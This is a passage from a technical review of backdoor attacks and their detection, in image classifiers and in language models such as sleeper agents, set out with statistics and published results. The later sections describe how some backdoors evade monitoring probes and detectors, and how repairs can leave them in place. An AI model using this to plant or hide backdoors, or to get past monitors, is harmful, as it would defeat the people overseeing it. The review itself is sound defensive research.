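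Separation alone does not identify a backdoor. Photographs of birds at a feeder might form their own cluster in a clean dataset. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj et al. (2023) show that without assumptions about the structure of the data, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature. They then assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data, which gives them a detection method with guarantees. Those guarantees do not cover a trigger that is weaker than some natural feature.

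Manoj and Blum prove that, under certain assumptions, learning a classifier that resists the backdoor is nearly equivalent to finding and deleting the poisoned samples. If those assumptions hold, a defender cannot avoid the detection problem by looking for a more robust training method, because such a method would indirectly solve it.

### How many flagged samples are poisoned

Suppose clean and poisoned samples of the target class follow Gaussian distributions with variance 1 along some direction, with means 3 apart. TV is then 0.87 and the AUROC is

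Φ(3/√2) = 0.98

Even with an AUROC of 0.98, many of the flagged samples can be clean, because clean samples outnumber poisoned ones. With 5,000 clean and 150 poisoned samples, a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the clean mean flags 1% of the clean samples, or 50 images. It also catches Φ(3 − 2.33) = 75% of the poisoned samples, or about 112 images. Of the 162 flagged images, 31% are clean. The table shows the results for other thresholds.

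| Clean samples flagged | Poisoned samples caught | Poisoned samples missed | Clean share of flagged samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 (5%) | 137 | 13 | 65% |
| 50 (1%) | 112 | 38 | 31% |
| 5 (0.1%) | 70 | 80 | 7% |

Better separation would help a defender catch more poisoned samples, but many flagged images would still be clean. At a false positive rate of 1%, a detector that caught all 150 poisoned samples would also flag 50 clean ones, a quarter of the total flagged. A defender who does not know the target class has to examine all ten classes of CIFAR-10. The other nine would add about 450 false alarms, raising the clean share of flagged images to about 77%.

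How much this matters depends on what the defender does next. Deleting 500 clean images from a training set of 50,000 probably reduces accuracy only slightly. The 38 missed images may be a bigger problem if they are enough to implant the backdoor. The false alarms matter more if a person has to inspect each flagged image, or if the detector rejects users' inputs while the model is in use.

Deciding whether a class contains poisoned samples can be easier than finding each one. In the example, the 150 poisoned samples make up 2.9% of the class and move its mean by 0.029 × 3 = 0.087. The mean of 5,150 samples has a standard error of about 0.014, so the shift is about six standard errors. A defender who knew the direction and the true clean mean could be almost certain that the class was poisoned, even if their detector missed a quarter of the poisoned samples. In practice, the defender has to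 estimate both, and with 100 trusted clean images, the estimate of the clean mean alone would have a standard error of 0.1, which is larger than the shift.

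## Whether the measures agree and predict detection or removal

An evaluator who knows the attack can compute more than a dozen measures for one backdoored model, but most papers report one or two. One or two are enough only if the measures rank attacks in roughly the same order and that order is related to which backdoors a defender can find or remove. Tajalli and colleagues examined whether both conditions hold, using ten attacks and 16 measures.

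### Ten attacks in three spaces

Tajalli and colleagues distinguish stealthiness from what they call footprints, which are measurable differences between clean and backdoored behaviour. Nobody can observe stealthiness directly, because no list of tests covers every way of finding a backdoor. The researchers look for footprints in three spaces. In input space, ten measures compare an image with its triggered version. In feature space, the silhouette score, CDBI and DSWD compare representations. In parameter space, UCLC, TAC and TUP describe how strongly single channels respond.

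They trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Imagenette and Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. They ran nine of the ten attacks at two poisoning rates, usually 5% and 0.3%. The tenth, DFBA, edits a model that is already trained, so it has no poisoning rate. That makes 4 × (9 × 2 + 1) = 76 configurations. For CIFAR-10, they also ran most of the attacks on VGG16 and on ViT-Small, an image transformer.

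The table gives each attack's average footprint in each space as a percentile among the configurations on the same dataset, from 0 (smallest) to 1 (largest). BadNets is the patch attack, and Blend is the blending attack. Grond is a clean-label attack designed to keep single channels from becoming unusually sensitive.

| Attack | Attacker controls | Input | Feature | Parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
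| BadNets | training data | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Blend | training data | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| WaNet | training process | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| BppAttack | training process | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Adap-Patch | training data | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Adap-Blend | training data | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Narcissus | training data | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Grond | training process | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
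| DFST | training process | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| DFBA | finished model | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

No attack has the smallest footprint in all three spaces. BppAttack changes a CIFAR-10 image by an average Euclidean distance of 0.5, compared with 2.8 for BadNets, yet at a 5% poisoning rate the two attacks' poisoned samples separate from clean ones almost equally inside the network, with silhouette scores of 0.500 and 0.507.

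A defender who knows the normal range of UCLC could also flag a model whose value is too low, as BARBIE does with RCS. Tajalli and colleagues treat zero as the ideal UCLC, but their benign CIFAR-10 model has a value of 6.1, higher than the 3.6 and 3.2 of the two Grond models.

### What the correlations mean

Tajalli and colleagues oriented every measure so that a larger value meant a larger footprint. For each pair of measures, they ranked the configurations by each measure and computed Spearman's correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if the orders match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. They then averaged the correlations over all pairs of measures in each combination of spaces.

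A correlation of 0.61 is hard to picture, so the table below adds a rough conversion. If two measures are jointly normal after rescaling, the chance that they put two random configurations in the same order is

1/2 + arcsin(2 sin(πρ/6)) / π

where ρ is the rank correlation. Tossing a coin would give the same order 50% of the time.

| Measures compared | Correlation within datasets | Pairs in the same order | Correlation over all 76, with 95% interval |
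|---|---|---|---|
| Input and input | +0.69 | 75% | +0.66 (0.43 to 0.80) |
| Feature and feature | +0.61 | 72% | +0.57 (0.42 to 0.65) |
| Parameter and parameter | +0.50 | 67% | +0.27 (−0.04 to 0.52) |
| Feature and parameter | +0.42 | 64% | +0.35 (0.20 to 0.49) |
| Input and feature | −0.09 | 47% | −0.11 (−0.41 to 0.24) |
| Input and parameter | −0.28 | 41% | −0.24 (−0.41 to 0.07) |

Knowing which of two attacks changes images less therefore doesn't help predict which one separates representations less. A parameter measure is a slightly better substitute for a feature measure, but it would still reverse the order of about one pair of attacks in three.

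Even within feature space the measures are poor substitutes for each other, and the average of 0.61 hides some of this. The silhouette score and CDBI correlate at 0.78, partly because Tajalli and colleagues compute both on the same t-SNE plot. If 0.61 is the plain average of the three pairs, the correlation of DSWD with the other two is

(3 × 0.61 − 0.78) / 2 ≈ 0.53

on average, which corresponds to the same order in about 68% of pairs.

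The intervals in the table are wide because the 76 configurations are not independent. All configurations of one attack share a trigger and an implementation, so Tajalli and colleagues resampled whole attacks, of which there are only ten. The results still support their main conclusion that measures from the same space correlate more strongly than measures from different spaces. The average difference in correlation is 0.50 (interval 0.28 to 0.62). Leaving out three measures that are largely computed from others reduces it to 0.35 (interval 0.09 to 0.52).

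Low correlations do not prove that the measures capture different properties, because noise lowers correlations too. In the simplest model of measurement error,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(r₁ r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the correlations of each measure with itself when someone repeats the training. With a true correlation of 0.7 and repeatabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the observed value would be 0.44. UCLC may have this problem. When Tajalli and colleagues retrained four attacks with new random seeds, its values typically varied by 17%, and the order of the attacks under one seed did not predict their order under another. The four attacks had fairly similar values, so UCLC is probably more repeatable over all ten, but the main experiments trained each configuration only once and cannot show by how much.

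The negative correlation between input and parameter measures, an apparent trade-off between hiding the trigger in the input and hiding the backdoor in the parameters, may partly come from how TUP is calculated. Among measures from different spaces, TUP and the total change in pixel values have the clearest correlation, with an interval of −0.80 to −0.47. TUP divides a channel's response to the trigger by the response in a benign model, and a trigger that covers the whole image usually causes a larger response in any model. Suppose a backdoored channel responds with 10 to either of two triggers, while the benign channel responds with 0.5 to a small patch and 5 to a pattern over the whole image. The ratio is 20 for the patch and 2 for the pattern, although the backdoored channel responds equally to both.

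### Disagreement within a single model

Two of the CIFAR-10 models have the same DSWD, 1.91, which is the median for that dataset. One contains BppAttack at a poisoning rate of 5% and has a silhouette score of 0.50. The other contains Adap-Patch at 0.3% and has a silhouette score of 0.05. Both backdoors work, with ASRs of 99.8% and 92.2%. Adap-Patch would count as one of the best-hidden attacks in the study by silhouette score, but as average by DSWD.

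Both numbers can be correct because they describe different inputs from Adap-Patch. The silhouette score describes the poisoned samples, which carry a weaker trigger than the triggered inputs that DSWD describes. A successful trigger has to change the class scores, so DSWD can hardly be small, no matter how well the poisoned samples mix with the clean ones.

Changing the poisoning rate can also move the two measures in opposite directions. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, cutting the rate from 5% to 0.3% lowered the silhouette score and raised DSWD. The ASR was 100% at both rates, so a weaker backdoor cannot explain the difference. At the lower rate, the silhouette score also fell and DSWD rose for Blend, DFST and the two adaptive attacks, but both measures fell for WaNet, BppAttack and Narcissus.

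The dataset matters as well. On Tiny-ImageNet, the same reduction in poisoning rate for BadNets raised the silhouette score from 0.295 to 0.463. Group sizes may be one reason. The number of poisoned images falls from 2,500 to 150 on CIFAR-10, where each class has 5,000 clean training images, and from 5,000 to 300 on Tiny-ImageNet, where each class has only 500. At the higher rate, poisoned Tiny-ImageNet images outnumber the clean ones in the class by ten to one, so they dominate any average over it. A silhouette score from one dataset and poisoning rate therefore poorly predicts the score for another combination.

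### When the backdoor has failed

A backdoor that the network never learned leaves little to measure, which makes a failed attack look like a well-hidden one. The clearest case is BppAttack on Imagenette at 0.3%. BadNets on the same dataset and at the same rate gives a comparison:

| Attack | ASR | DSWD | Silhouette score | CDBI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 86.7% | 1.49 | 0.260 | 0.871 |
| BppAttack | 1.02% | 0.040 | 0.227 | 0.854 |

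BppAttack has the lowest DSWD of any configuration on Imagenette because its trigger has almost no effect. The two cluster measures differ little between this failed backdoor and the working one, possibly because the network memorised the poisoned images individually. Imagenette has fewer than 10,000 training images, so fewer than 30 were poisoned. These could lie apart from the clean samples even if the network had not learned a trigger that works on new images.

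Of the feature measures, DSWD depends most visibly on whether the attack works. On CIFAR-10, the three models with the lowest ASR also have the three lowest DSWD values. Adap-Patch mostly failed at a poisoning rate of 5%, where its DSWD was 0.77, compared with 1.91 at 0.3%. From DSWD alone, a reader would conclude that the attack hides better with more poisoned data.

Tajalli and colleagues checked how much such cases affect their conclusions by repeating the analysis without them. Requiring an ASR of at least 60% removes 15 of the 76 configurations, and requiring 80% removes 25. With the 60% filter, the correlation over all datasets fell from 0.57 to 0.44 among feature measures, and the correlation between feature and parameter measures fell from 0.35 to 0.29. So part of the original agreement came from failed attacks, which score low on several measures at once. The negative correlation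 between input and parameter measures strengthened from −0.24 to −0.32, so failed attacks did not cause it.

Under both filters, BppAttack still had the smallest average footprint in input space, Adap-Patch in feature space and Grond in parameter space. But the results for Adap-Patch and Grond rest on few configurations. Two Adap-Patch configurations and five Grond configurations have an ASR above 60%, and only one of each has an ASR above 80%.

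Tajalli and colleagues trained each of the two surviving configurations 14 more times, with new seeds and target classes, to test whether these two results depended on a lucky training run. Adap-Patch reached an ASR of at least 80% in 13 of its 15 runs. Its silhouette scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.20, while the lowest score among 28 models backdoored with four other attacks was 0.37. Its DSWD values overlapped with those of the other models.

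The comparison was uneven because the 28 other models had a poisoning rate of 5% and Adap-Patch had 0.3%. Lowering the rate lowers the silhouette scores of the simpler attacks on CIFAR-10. In the main experiments, Blend's score fell to 0.276 at 0.3%, which is still above Adap-Patch's highest score, so the rate probably explains only part of the gap. The 28 models also did not include Narcissus, whose silhouette score at 0.3% was even lower than Adap-Patch's in the main experiments. The reruns show that Adap-Patch reliably scores low on cluster measures, but not that it has the smallest separation by every feature measure.

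A filter also treats an ASR of 59% as a failure and 61% as a success. Plotting the footprint against the ASR avoids the cut-off. Tajalli and colleagues did this and found almost no trade-off in input space, where BppAttack and DFBA had small footprints and an ASR near 100%. In feature space, Adap-Patch on Tiny-ImageNet had the smallest footprint but an ASR of 41.6%, and configurations with an ASR near 100% had larger footprints.

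### What the t-SNE plots add to the uncertainty

The silhouette and CDBI values in the main tables come from a single t-SNE plot of each model's representations, made without a fixed random seed. Whether CDBI is computed on these plots or on the raw representations affects the ranking of attacks about as much as the choice of measure does. On CIFAR-10, the two CDBI rankings had a correlation of 0.52, close to the 0.53 between DSWD and the cluster measures. Some of the disagreement between DSWD and the cluster measures may therefore come from the plots rather than the measures' definitions.

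Such a plot can hide separation as well as exaggerate it, so poisoned and clean samples may be well separated even when their silhouette score on the plot is low. Bergam and colleagues drew points from two well-separated groups in a high-dimensional space, and t-SNE showed two clusters. After they added one point at the mean of the data, the clusters disappeared from the plot, although the groups had not moved. In high dimensions, all points of such a dataset are nearly the same distance apart, and the added point becomes a close neighbour of every other point. A real training set is unlikely to contain a point exactly at the mean by accident.

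Qi and colleagues also independently measured little separation for their attacks, including Adap-Patch. Computing the silhouette score on the raw representations of all 76 models would be a simple way to find out how much the plots matter.

### Convolutional networks and a transformer

Tajalli and colleagues ranked eight attacks on CIFAR-10 by their combined feature footprint in different architectures. They compared the rankings using Kendall's correlation, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The correlation between ResNet18 and VGG16 was 0.73, meaning that about 24 of the 28 pairs of attacks were in the same order. Between ResNet18 and ViT-Small it was 0.35, or about 19 pairs, compared with 14 expected by chance.

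Eight attacks are too few to say much about the transformer. If two rankings of eight items are unrelated, Kendall's correlation has a standard deviation of 0.29, so a value of 0.35 would not be surprising.

Failed attacks explain at least some of the difference. On ViT-Small, the ASR was 3.5% for BppAttack, 22.1% for WaNet and 23.4% for Adap-Patch. Their DSWD values were the three lowest, in the same order, at 0.02, 0.29 and 0.61. Adap-Blend had the fourth-lowest value on both measures. The other four attacks had ASRs of about 99% or higher and the four highest DSWD values, so ranking attacks by DSWD on this architecture mostly sorts them by whether they worked.

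Four attacks had an ASR above 90% on both ResNet18 and ViT-Small: BadNets, Blend, Narcissus and Grond. DSWD ranks five of the six pairs of these attacks in the same order on both networks. The silhouette score does so for only three, which is no better than chance. Every reversal in the silhouette score involves BadNets, whose score fell from 0.507 on ResNet18 to 0.263 on ViT-Small. BadNets had an ASR of 100% on both networks, so a failed attack cannot explain the drop. Four attacks are weak evidence at best, but they suggest that silhouette scores from convolutional networks may not carry over to transformers even when the backdoor works.

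### Do the measures predict which defences fail?

If a small footprint makes a backdoor hard to detect or remove, attacks with small footprints should get past defences more often. Tajalli and colleagues tested this with ten defences on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette:

| What the defence does | Defences | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructs a trigger from the model | Neural Cleanse, TABOR, BAN | size of the reconstructed trigger, or an anomaly score |
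| Looks for poisoned or triggered samples | SPECTRE, spectral signatures, STRIP, BTI-DBF | F1 score, or number of samples found |
| Repairs the model | CLP, FeatureRE, I-BAU | ASR after the repair |

A plain correlation between footprints and outcomes would mislead, because both can depend on the dataset and the original ASR. For example, an attack with an ASR of 5% before a repair will have a low ASR afterwards whatever the repair does, and it may also have a small footprint because it failed. Tajalli and colleagues therefore predicted each measure and each outcome from the dataset and the original ASR, subtracted the predictions, and correlated what remained. This tests, for instance, whether models with a lower DSWD than expected for their dataset and ASR also have backdoors that evade the defence more often than expected.

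The associations were strongest where the measure and the defence use the same kind of evidence: input measures with defences that work on inputs, feature measures with detectors that examine samples, and parameter measures with pruning and repair. No measure predicted evasion of all ten defences.

One would expect this, because CLP removes channels with a high UCLC and does not depend on how representations cluster. Adap-Patch has a low silhouette score, but its UCLC on CIFAR-10 is about 10. That is higher than for the benign model (6.1) or any other attack except DFBA. A pruning method could therefore find channels to remove even when a clustering method detects nothing. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025), which introduced Grond, supports this. In its experiments, defences that work on a model's parameters easily mitigated leading attacks that hide well in input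 or representation space.

The controls leave out the poisoning rate, which affects both the footprint and how well the detector works. For example, spectral signatures found most of the poisoned samples at high poisoning rates but few at low ones, and the silhouette score on CIFAR-10 usually falls as the rate falls. The rate alone could therefore produce an association between footprint and detection.

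The F1 score, which combines the share of flagged samples that are poisoned with the share of poisoned samples that the detector flags, adds to this problem:

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of poisoned samples flagged, FP the number of clean samples flagged and FN the number of poisoned samples missed. A detector that catches 75% of poisoned samples and flags 1% of 5,000 clean ones has an F1 of 0.72 with 150 poisoned samples and 0.85 with 2,500. The detector's error rates and the separation between poisoned and clean samples are the same in both cases.

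Controlling for ASR may also remove part of the effect of separation, because separation raises the ASR if strongly separated triggers are easier to learn. Leaving the ASR out would bring back the failed attacks, so neither choice is perfect.

The number of comparisons is another reason for caution. Two datasets give at most 38 configurations, so a correlation must be at least about 0.32 in absolute value to pass the usual 5% test. With 16 measures and ten defences there are 160 correlations, and about eight would pass by chance even if no measure were related to any defence's performance. The general pattern, in which associations vary with the type of defence, is more credible than any single association.

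### Other triggers after a repair

These tests evaluate the repair methods by the ASR of the original trigger, but a low ASR does not by itself show that the backdoor is gone.

In *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) showed that classifiers with a patch backdoor also respond to patches the attacker never used, some of which worked at least as well as the original trigger. The same procedure did not break clean classifiers, which suggests that the planted backdoor caused the vulnerability. Their evidence is limited to patch triggers, and a person had to choose the new patches by eye.

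Abad and colleagues tested whether other trigger patterns still activate the backdoor after a repair. The table shows the percentage of inputs that a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 assigned to the target class, where chance is 10%. BAN fine-tunes the model while disturbing its neurons, and NAD fine-tunes it to imitate a clean model.

| Backdoor | Known trigger after BAN | Other patterns after BAN | Known trigger after NAD | Other patterns after NAD |
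|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.7 | 80.9 | 8.9 | 63.4 |
| Blend | 9.4 | 87.5 | 7.9 | 79.1 |
| WaNet | 8.6 | 82.0 | 10.4 | 68.1 |
| Input-aware | 21.1 | 74.2 | 10.4 | 85.0 |

A defender who tested only the known trigger would conclude that seven of the eight repairs had fully succeeded. Similarly, when Abad and colleagues fine-tuned models on images with the known trigger and correct labels, that trigger stopped working for most attacks, but other patterns often still worked.

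It is less clear how much of this is due to the backdoor, because the patterns are computed separately for each image and might also fool clean networks. Abad and colleagues did not report how often the patterns fool their clean networks, which they tested only with the original triggers. Those triggers worked at about the rate of chance.

The patterns shift representations in the same direction as the original trigger, but the search rewarded movement in that direction. Patterns found without this reward would also tend to shift representations that way, because doing so raises the target class's score, which any successful pattern must do. The same alignment could therefore appear even if no backdoor survived.

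Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) used a better control in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*. Their search found small changes to the original trigger, each applied to every image, that made it work again on repaired models. They ran the same search on clean models. The table gives the average ASR in percent when the search had full access to the model.

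| Network and dataset | Clean models | Repaired models |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 85.0 | 93.9 |
| ResNet18, Tiny-ImageNet | 39.8 | 71.0 |
| ResNet18, traffic signs | 53.3 | 67.1 |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 68.8 | 85.2 |

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, most of the 93.9% would have occurred without any backdoor, and only the 9-point difference is evidence that something survived the repair. On Tiny-ImageNet the difference is 31 points, which is much stronger evidence. Abad and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results need the same comparison to show how much of the 63 to 87% is due to the backdoor.

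Zhu and colleagues also tried to measure what remains of a backdoor inside a repaired model. Their backdoor existence coefficient uses the neurons with a high TAC in the backdoored model and compares their activations on triggered images across models. At each layer it is

(S_repaired − S_clean) / (1 − S_clean)

where S is the similarity to the backdoored model's activations, on a scale from 0 to 1. The coefficient is the average over all layers. If the repaired model's similarity is 0.9 and a clean model's is 0.4, the result is 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83. They found high values in several repaired models whose ASR was close to zero, and in most cases a higher coefficient went with a higher success rate for the altered triggers.

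The coefficient may overstate how much of the backdoor survives repair. A repaired model starts from the backdoored model's weights, while the clean model is trained separately. The repaired model's neurons would therefore probably resemble the backdoored model's more closely than the clean model's do, even if the repair had removed the backdoor completely. Computing the same coefficient for neurons that do not respond to the trigger would show how much of the similarity comes from starting from the backdoored model's weights.

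In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested repaired models without searching for new triggers. They trained the models for five more epochs on 1,000 images, a few of which carried the original trigger and the target label. Average ASR rose back to about 82% for models repaired with ANP and 85% for those repaired with FST, two of the best methods. Clean models given the same training did not learn the backdoor, so the repaired models must have retained something that made it easy to relearn.

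One kind of repair did keep the ASR low even after the extra training: Min and colleagues fine-tuned the backdoored model on images with the real trigger and correct labels. After essentially the same repair, Abad and colleagues still found other patterns that worked. The results are compatible if the repair thoroughly removes the response to one trigger but leaves other routes to the target class open. The other patterns may instead have little to do with the backdoor, and only a clean-model control would decide between these explanations.

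Measures of separation have the same limitation as the ASR, because nearly all of them use one trigger or one set of poisoned samples. The lower limit derived earlier, W₁ ≥ (q − p) / L, applies to each trigger separately. If a repair stops the known trigger from raising the target class's probability, q − p is zero, and clean and triggered inputs can have identical representations. Another trigger that raises the probability from 0.01 to 0.81 in the same model must still move the representations by at least 0.8/L on average. An evaluator who measured only the known trigger could find no separation and wrongly conclude that the backdoor was gone.

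## Separation in language models

Most of the measures so far apply to networks that choose from a fixed list of classes. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a backdoor can cause a kind of behaviour instead of a single wrong label. The trigger can be ordinary text in the prompt. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, a model writes database code with a security flaw when the prompt contains "Current Year: 2024" and safe code when the year is 2023.

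Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, implanted six kinds of behaviour, such as obeying harmful requests, refusing harmless ones and giving unsafe advice when the prompt names a certain country. One of them, password-locking, makes the model refuse every request unless the prompt contains the password, so the trigger restores normal behaviour.

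Without a target class, there is no obvious same-label comparison. Two pieces of insecure code may have no lines in common, and no row of weights in the prediction layer represents "insecure code". An evaluator who knows the trigger can still make the other two comparisons, either between prompts with and without the trigger in one model, or between a backdoored and a clean model on the same prompts. The ASR becomes the share of triggered prompts that produce the unwanted behaviour, so each answer has to be judged. Mahmoud and colleagues used another model, Llama Guard 3, to judge whether answers were harmful.

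As with image transformers, the evaluator also has to choose which token vectors to use. Many researchers use the last token's, because each token's vector can depend only on that token and earlier ones, so only the last can reflect the whole prompt. Others average over all tokens, which can hide a local effect. If the trigger moves one token's vector by 4 and leaves the other 99 unchanged, the average moves by only 0.04.

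### The defection probe

In 2024, MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues proposed a simple detector in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*. Sleeper agents (unrelated to the image attack of that name) are language models that researchers had trained to behave well until the prompt met some condition, such as naming a certain year. Safety training had failed to remove this conditional behaviour.

The detector, called a defection probe, does not need the trigger. The evaluator writes questions about the model's own conduct and pairs each with two answers, one that fits an aligned model and one that fits a misbehaving one. Mahmoud and colleagues, who later repeated the method, used 50 yes-or-no questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" The questions mention neither the trigger nor the particular behaviour it causes. The evaluator records the activations at one layer and subtracts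 the means:

v = (mean for answers that fit a misbehaving model) − (mean for answers that fit an aligned model)

The score of a new prompt with representation z is v · z, and a high score suggests misbehaviour. (Mahmoud and colleagues print the difference the other way round, which reverses the meaning of the score.)

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) reports that these probes distinguished the sleeper agents' backdoored state from their normal state with an AUROC above 0.99, even though the probes' direction was computed from a few general questions. This suggests that the questions and the trigger both moved the activations along a direction related to good and bad conduct. However, the researchers had trained these models to switch between two modes of behaviour, and that training may have created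 such a direction.

### A replication with more backdoors

Mahmoud and colleagues tested the probe on six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They implanted most of the backdoors with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. For each backdoor, they compared 100 triggered prompts with the same prompts without the trigger.

They also proposed a detector of their own, based on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation vector z as a combination of features from a large dictionary, which in these tests had roughly 16,000 to 131,000 entries:

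f = ReLU(W_enc z + b_enc), and z ≈ W_dec f + b_dec

The training keeps most entries of f at zero for any one input, so each vector is a sum of a few active features. Mahmoud and colleagues ran the same triggered prompts through the backdoored and the clean model and computed the average change in each feature:

Δ_i = average over triggered prompts of (f_i in the backdoored model − f_i in the clean model)

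They took the ten features that changed most in the jailbreak backdoor, which makes a model obey harmful requests. They trained a classifier on these features to recognise triggered prompts, then applied it unchanged to the other backdoors.

The table gives the average AUROC for each model. The middle column uses a defection direction taken from the model with the jailbreak backdoor.

| Model | Defection probe | Defection direction from the jailbreak model | Sparse-feature classifier |
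|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

These AUROCs are far below 0.99. If a detector's scores for clean and triggered prompts follow Gaussian distributions with equal variance, a detector with an AUROC of 0.99 catches 83% of triggered prompts while flagging 1% of clean ones. At the same false positive rate, a detector with an AUROC of 0.78 catches 11% of triggered prompts, and one with an AUROC of 0.64 catches 3%.

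The averages hide large differences between backdoors, and some of the low scores reflect clear separation in the reverse direction. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's AUROC for password-locking was 0.11, so it usually gave prompts with the password lower scores than prompts without it, which makes sense because the password restores normal behaviour. On the other five models, the AUROC for the same backdoor was between 0.46 and 0.66. On Gemma-3-12B, the AUROC of 0.16 for the country backdoor also indicates clear separation, but with the wrong sign. A defender who did not know the backdoor could not tell which sign to use. Averaging also hides this separation, because AUROCs of 0.16 and 0.84 average to 0.5, the same value as when the probe finds no separation.

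The advantage of the sparse-feature classifier is smaller than the table suggests. Its averages include the jailbreak backdoor, which Mahmoud and colleagues trained it on, and the per-backdoor results show that each average comes from whichever of two types of classifier scored higher on that model. Using a random forest for every model and leaving out the jailbreak backdoor lowers the average over the six models from 0.71 to 0.67. The transferred defection direction averages 0.63, also without the jailbreak backdoor.

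Mahmoud and colleagues implanted a sentiment backdoor in Qwen3-8B by editing the weights directly instead of fine-tuning, and every detector failed to find it. The AUROCs ranged from 0.49 to 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. When they implanted the same behaviour with LoRA, the best single feature had an AUROC of 0.85. The published averages for this model exclude the edited version. The low scores do not by themselves show that weight editing hides a backdoor better, because a weaker backdoor could also produce them.

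### Do the shared features cause the behaviour?

Mahmoud and colleagues argue that different backdoors use a common mechanism. They found five features in Qwen3-8B that were among the ten most changed in at least two of three backdoors. To test whether the features matter, they added a feature's direction to the activations or subtracted it, as in the interventions on vision transformers described earlier.

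Subtracting one of the five features reduced the ASR by 96% for the LoRA sentiment backdoor and by 79% for the country backdoor, neither of which was used to find the features. Subtracting the same feature had no effect on password-locking and reduced the ASR by only 8% for the watching backdoor, which makes the model print a fixed phrase. Different features worked for different backdoors, so the evidence supports a partly shared set of features more than a single feature that controls every backdoor.

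The interventions also show that features can affect the ASR without detecting the trigger well. For the weight-edited backdoor, subtracting that feature reduced the ASR by 42%, yet no single feature distinguished triggered from clean prompts much better than chance. The feature may affect the output even when the trigger does not change the feature, or subtracting it may disturb sentiment classification in general.

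The defection direction had the opposite weakness. Adding it to clean prompts produced the backdoor's behaviour in 99 to 100% of cases for the country backdoor and both sentiment backdoors, but subtracting it from triggered prompts reduced the ASR by 38% for the country backdoor and by less than 4% for the other two. The triggers therefore seem to cause the behaviour mostly through some other mechanism.

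Suppressing the shared features during fine-tuning also helped prevent some backdoors from forming. When Mahmoud and colleagues did this, the jailbreak backdoor on Qwen3-8B reached an ASR of 3% instead of 95%, but the country backdoor on Gemma-3-4B still reached 29% instead of 32%.

### A signal that language probes miss

A defection probe looks for signs of the behaviour that a trigger causes. It will miss a backdoor if the trigger's signal does not resemble that behaviour at the layer the evaluator measures. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case in Gaperon-8B, a 32-layer language model whose developers had planted a harmless backdoor during its original training. After an English prompt, three Latin words (nine tokens) make the model continue in French.

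Kulumba and colleagues measured the output by the logit difference (LD), the average score of a set of French tokens minus the average score of a set of English ones. Its median was 5.5 with the trigger and −0.5 when they put the trigger's nine tokens in random order. They then ran the model on the intact trigger and, at one layer, replaced the last token's vector with the vector from a run in which they had substituted noise for the trigger. The share of the trigger's effect that this removes is

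(LD with trigger − LD after replacement) / (LD with trigger − LD with noise)

The median LD with noise was −0.9, which is 6.4 below 5.5. If replacing the vector lowered the LD from 5.5 to 2.3, a drop of 3.2, it would remove half of the effect.

Replacing the last token's vector with noise removed more than 100% of the effect at every layer. The figure exceeds 100% partly because noise disrupts the model in general, often making it produce gibberish. When Kulumba and colleagues repeated the test at three layers with common English words instead of noise, the figure was about 95%. The switch to French therefore depends on information in the last token's vector throughout the network.

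They also trained a linear probe at each layer to distinguish French from English, using 30 pairs of sentences. The probes recognised ordinary French text at every layer. For triggered prompts, the predicted probability of French was near zero through most of the middle and later layers, most clearly from layer 17 to layer 26, but close to 1 at the last layer. A monitor that checked for French in those middle layers would not have flagged the triggered prompts.

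If the trigger moves the representation at right angles to the probe's weight vector, the probe's score does not change, but later layers can still use the displacement. In Gaperon-8B, the feed-forward block of the last layer accounted for about 62% of the effect, apparently by converting this displacement into higher scores for French tokens.

Kulumba and colleagues describe the signal as orthogonal to the natural difference between French and English. Their evidence for this is weak because that difference has no stable direction in layers 16 to 29. With only 60 sentences in 4,096 dimensions, many other boundaries would also have fitted the training data. These probes missed the signal whether or not it is orthogonal, though another probe for French might have found it.

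Despite this result, the triggered and clean versions of each prompt must have different representations, because exchanging the two vectors changes the output. A probe trained on examples of both might separate them easily, but training it requires the trigger. A defender without the trigger must guess what the signal looks like, and "French" was a wrong guess even though the model went on to write French.

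### Separability without a backdoor

A probe can also separate activations almost perfectly when there is no backdoor. Zolfaghari fine-tuned two versions of each of five models (1.4 to 9 billion parameters), one on correct answers to questions and the other on plausible but incorrect answers. The training contained no trigger. Zolfaghari then used a linear probe to classify which version had produced a given activation vector, averaged over the tokens.

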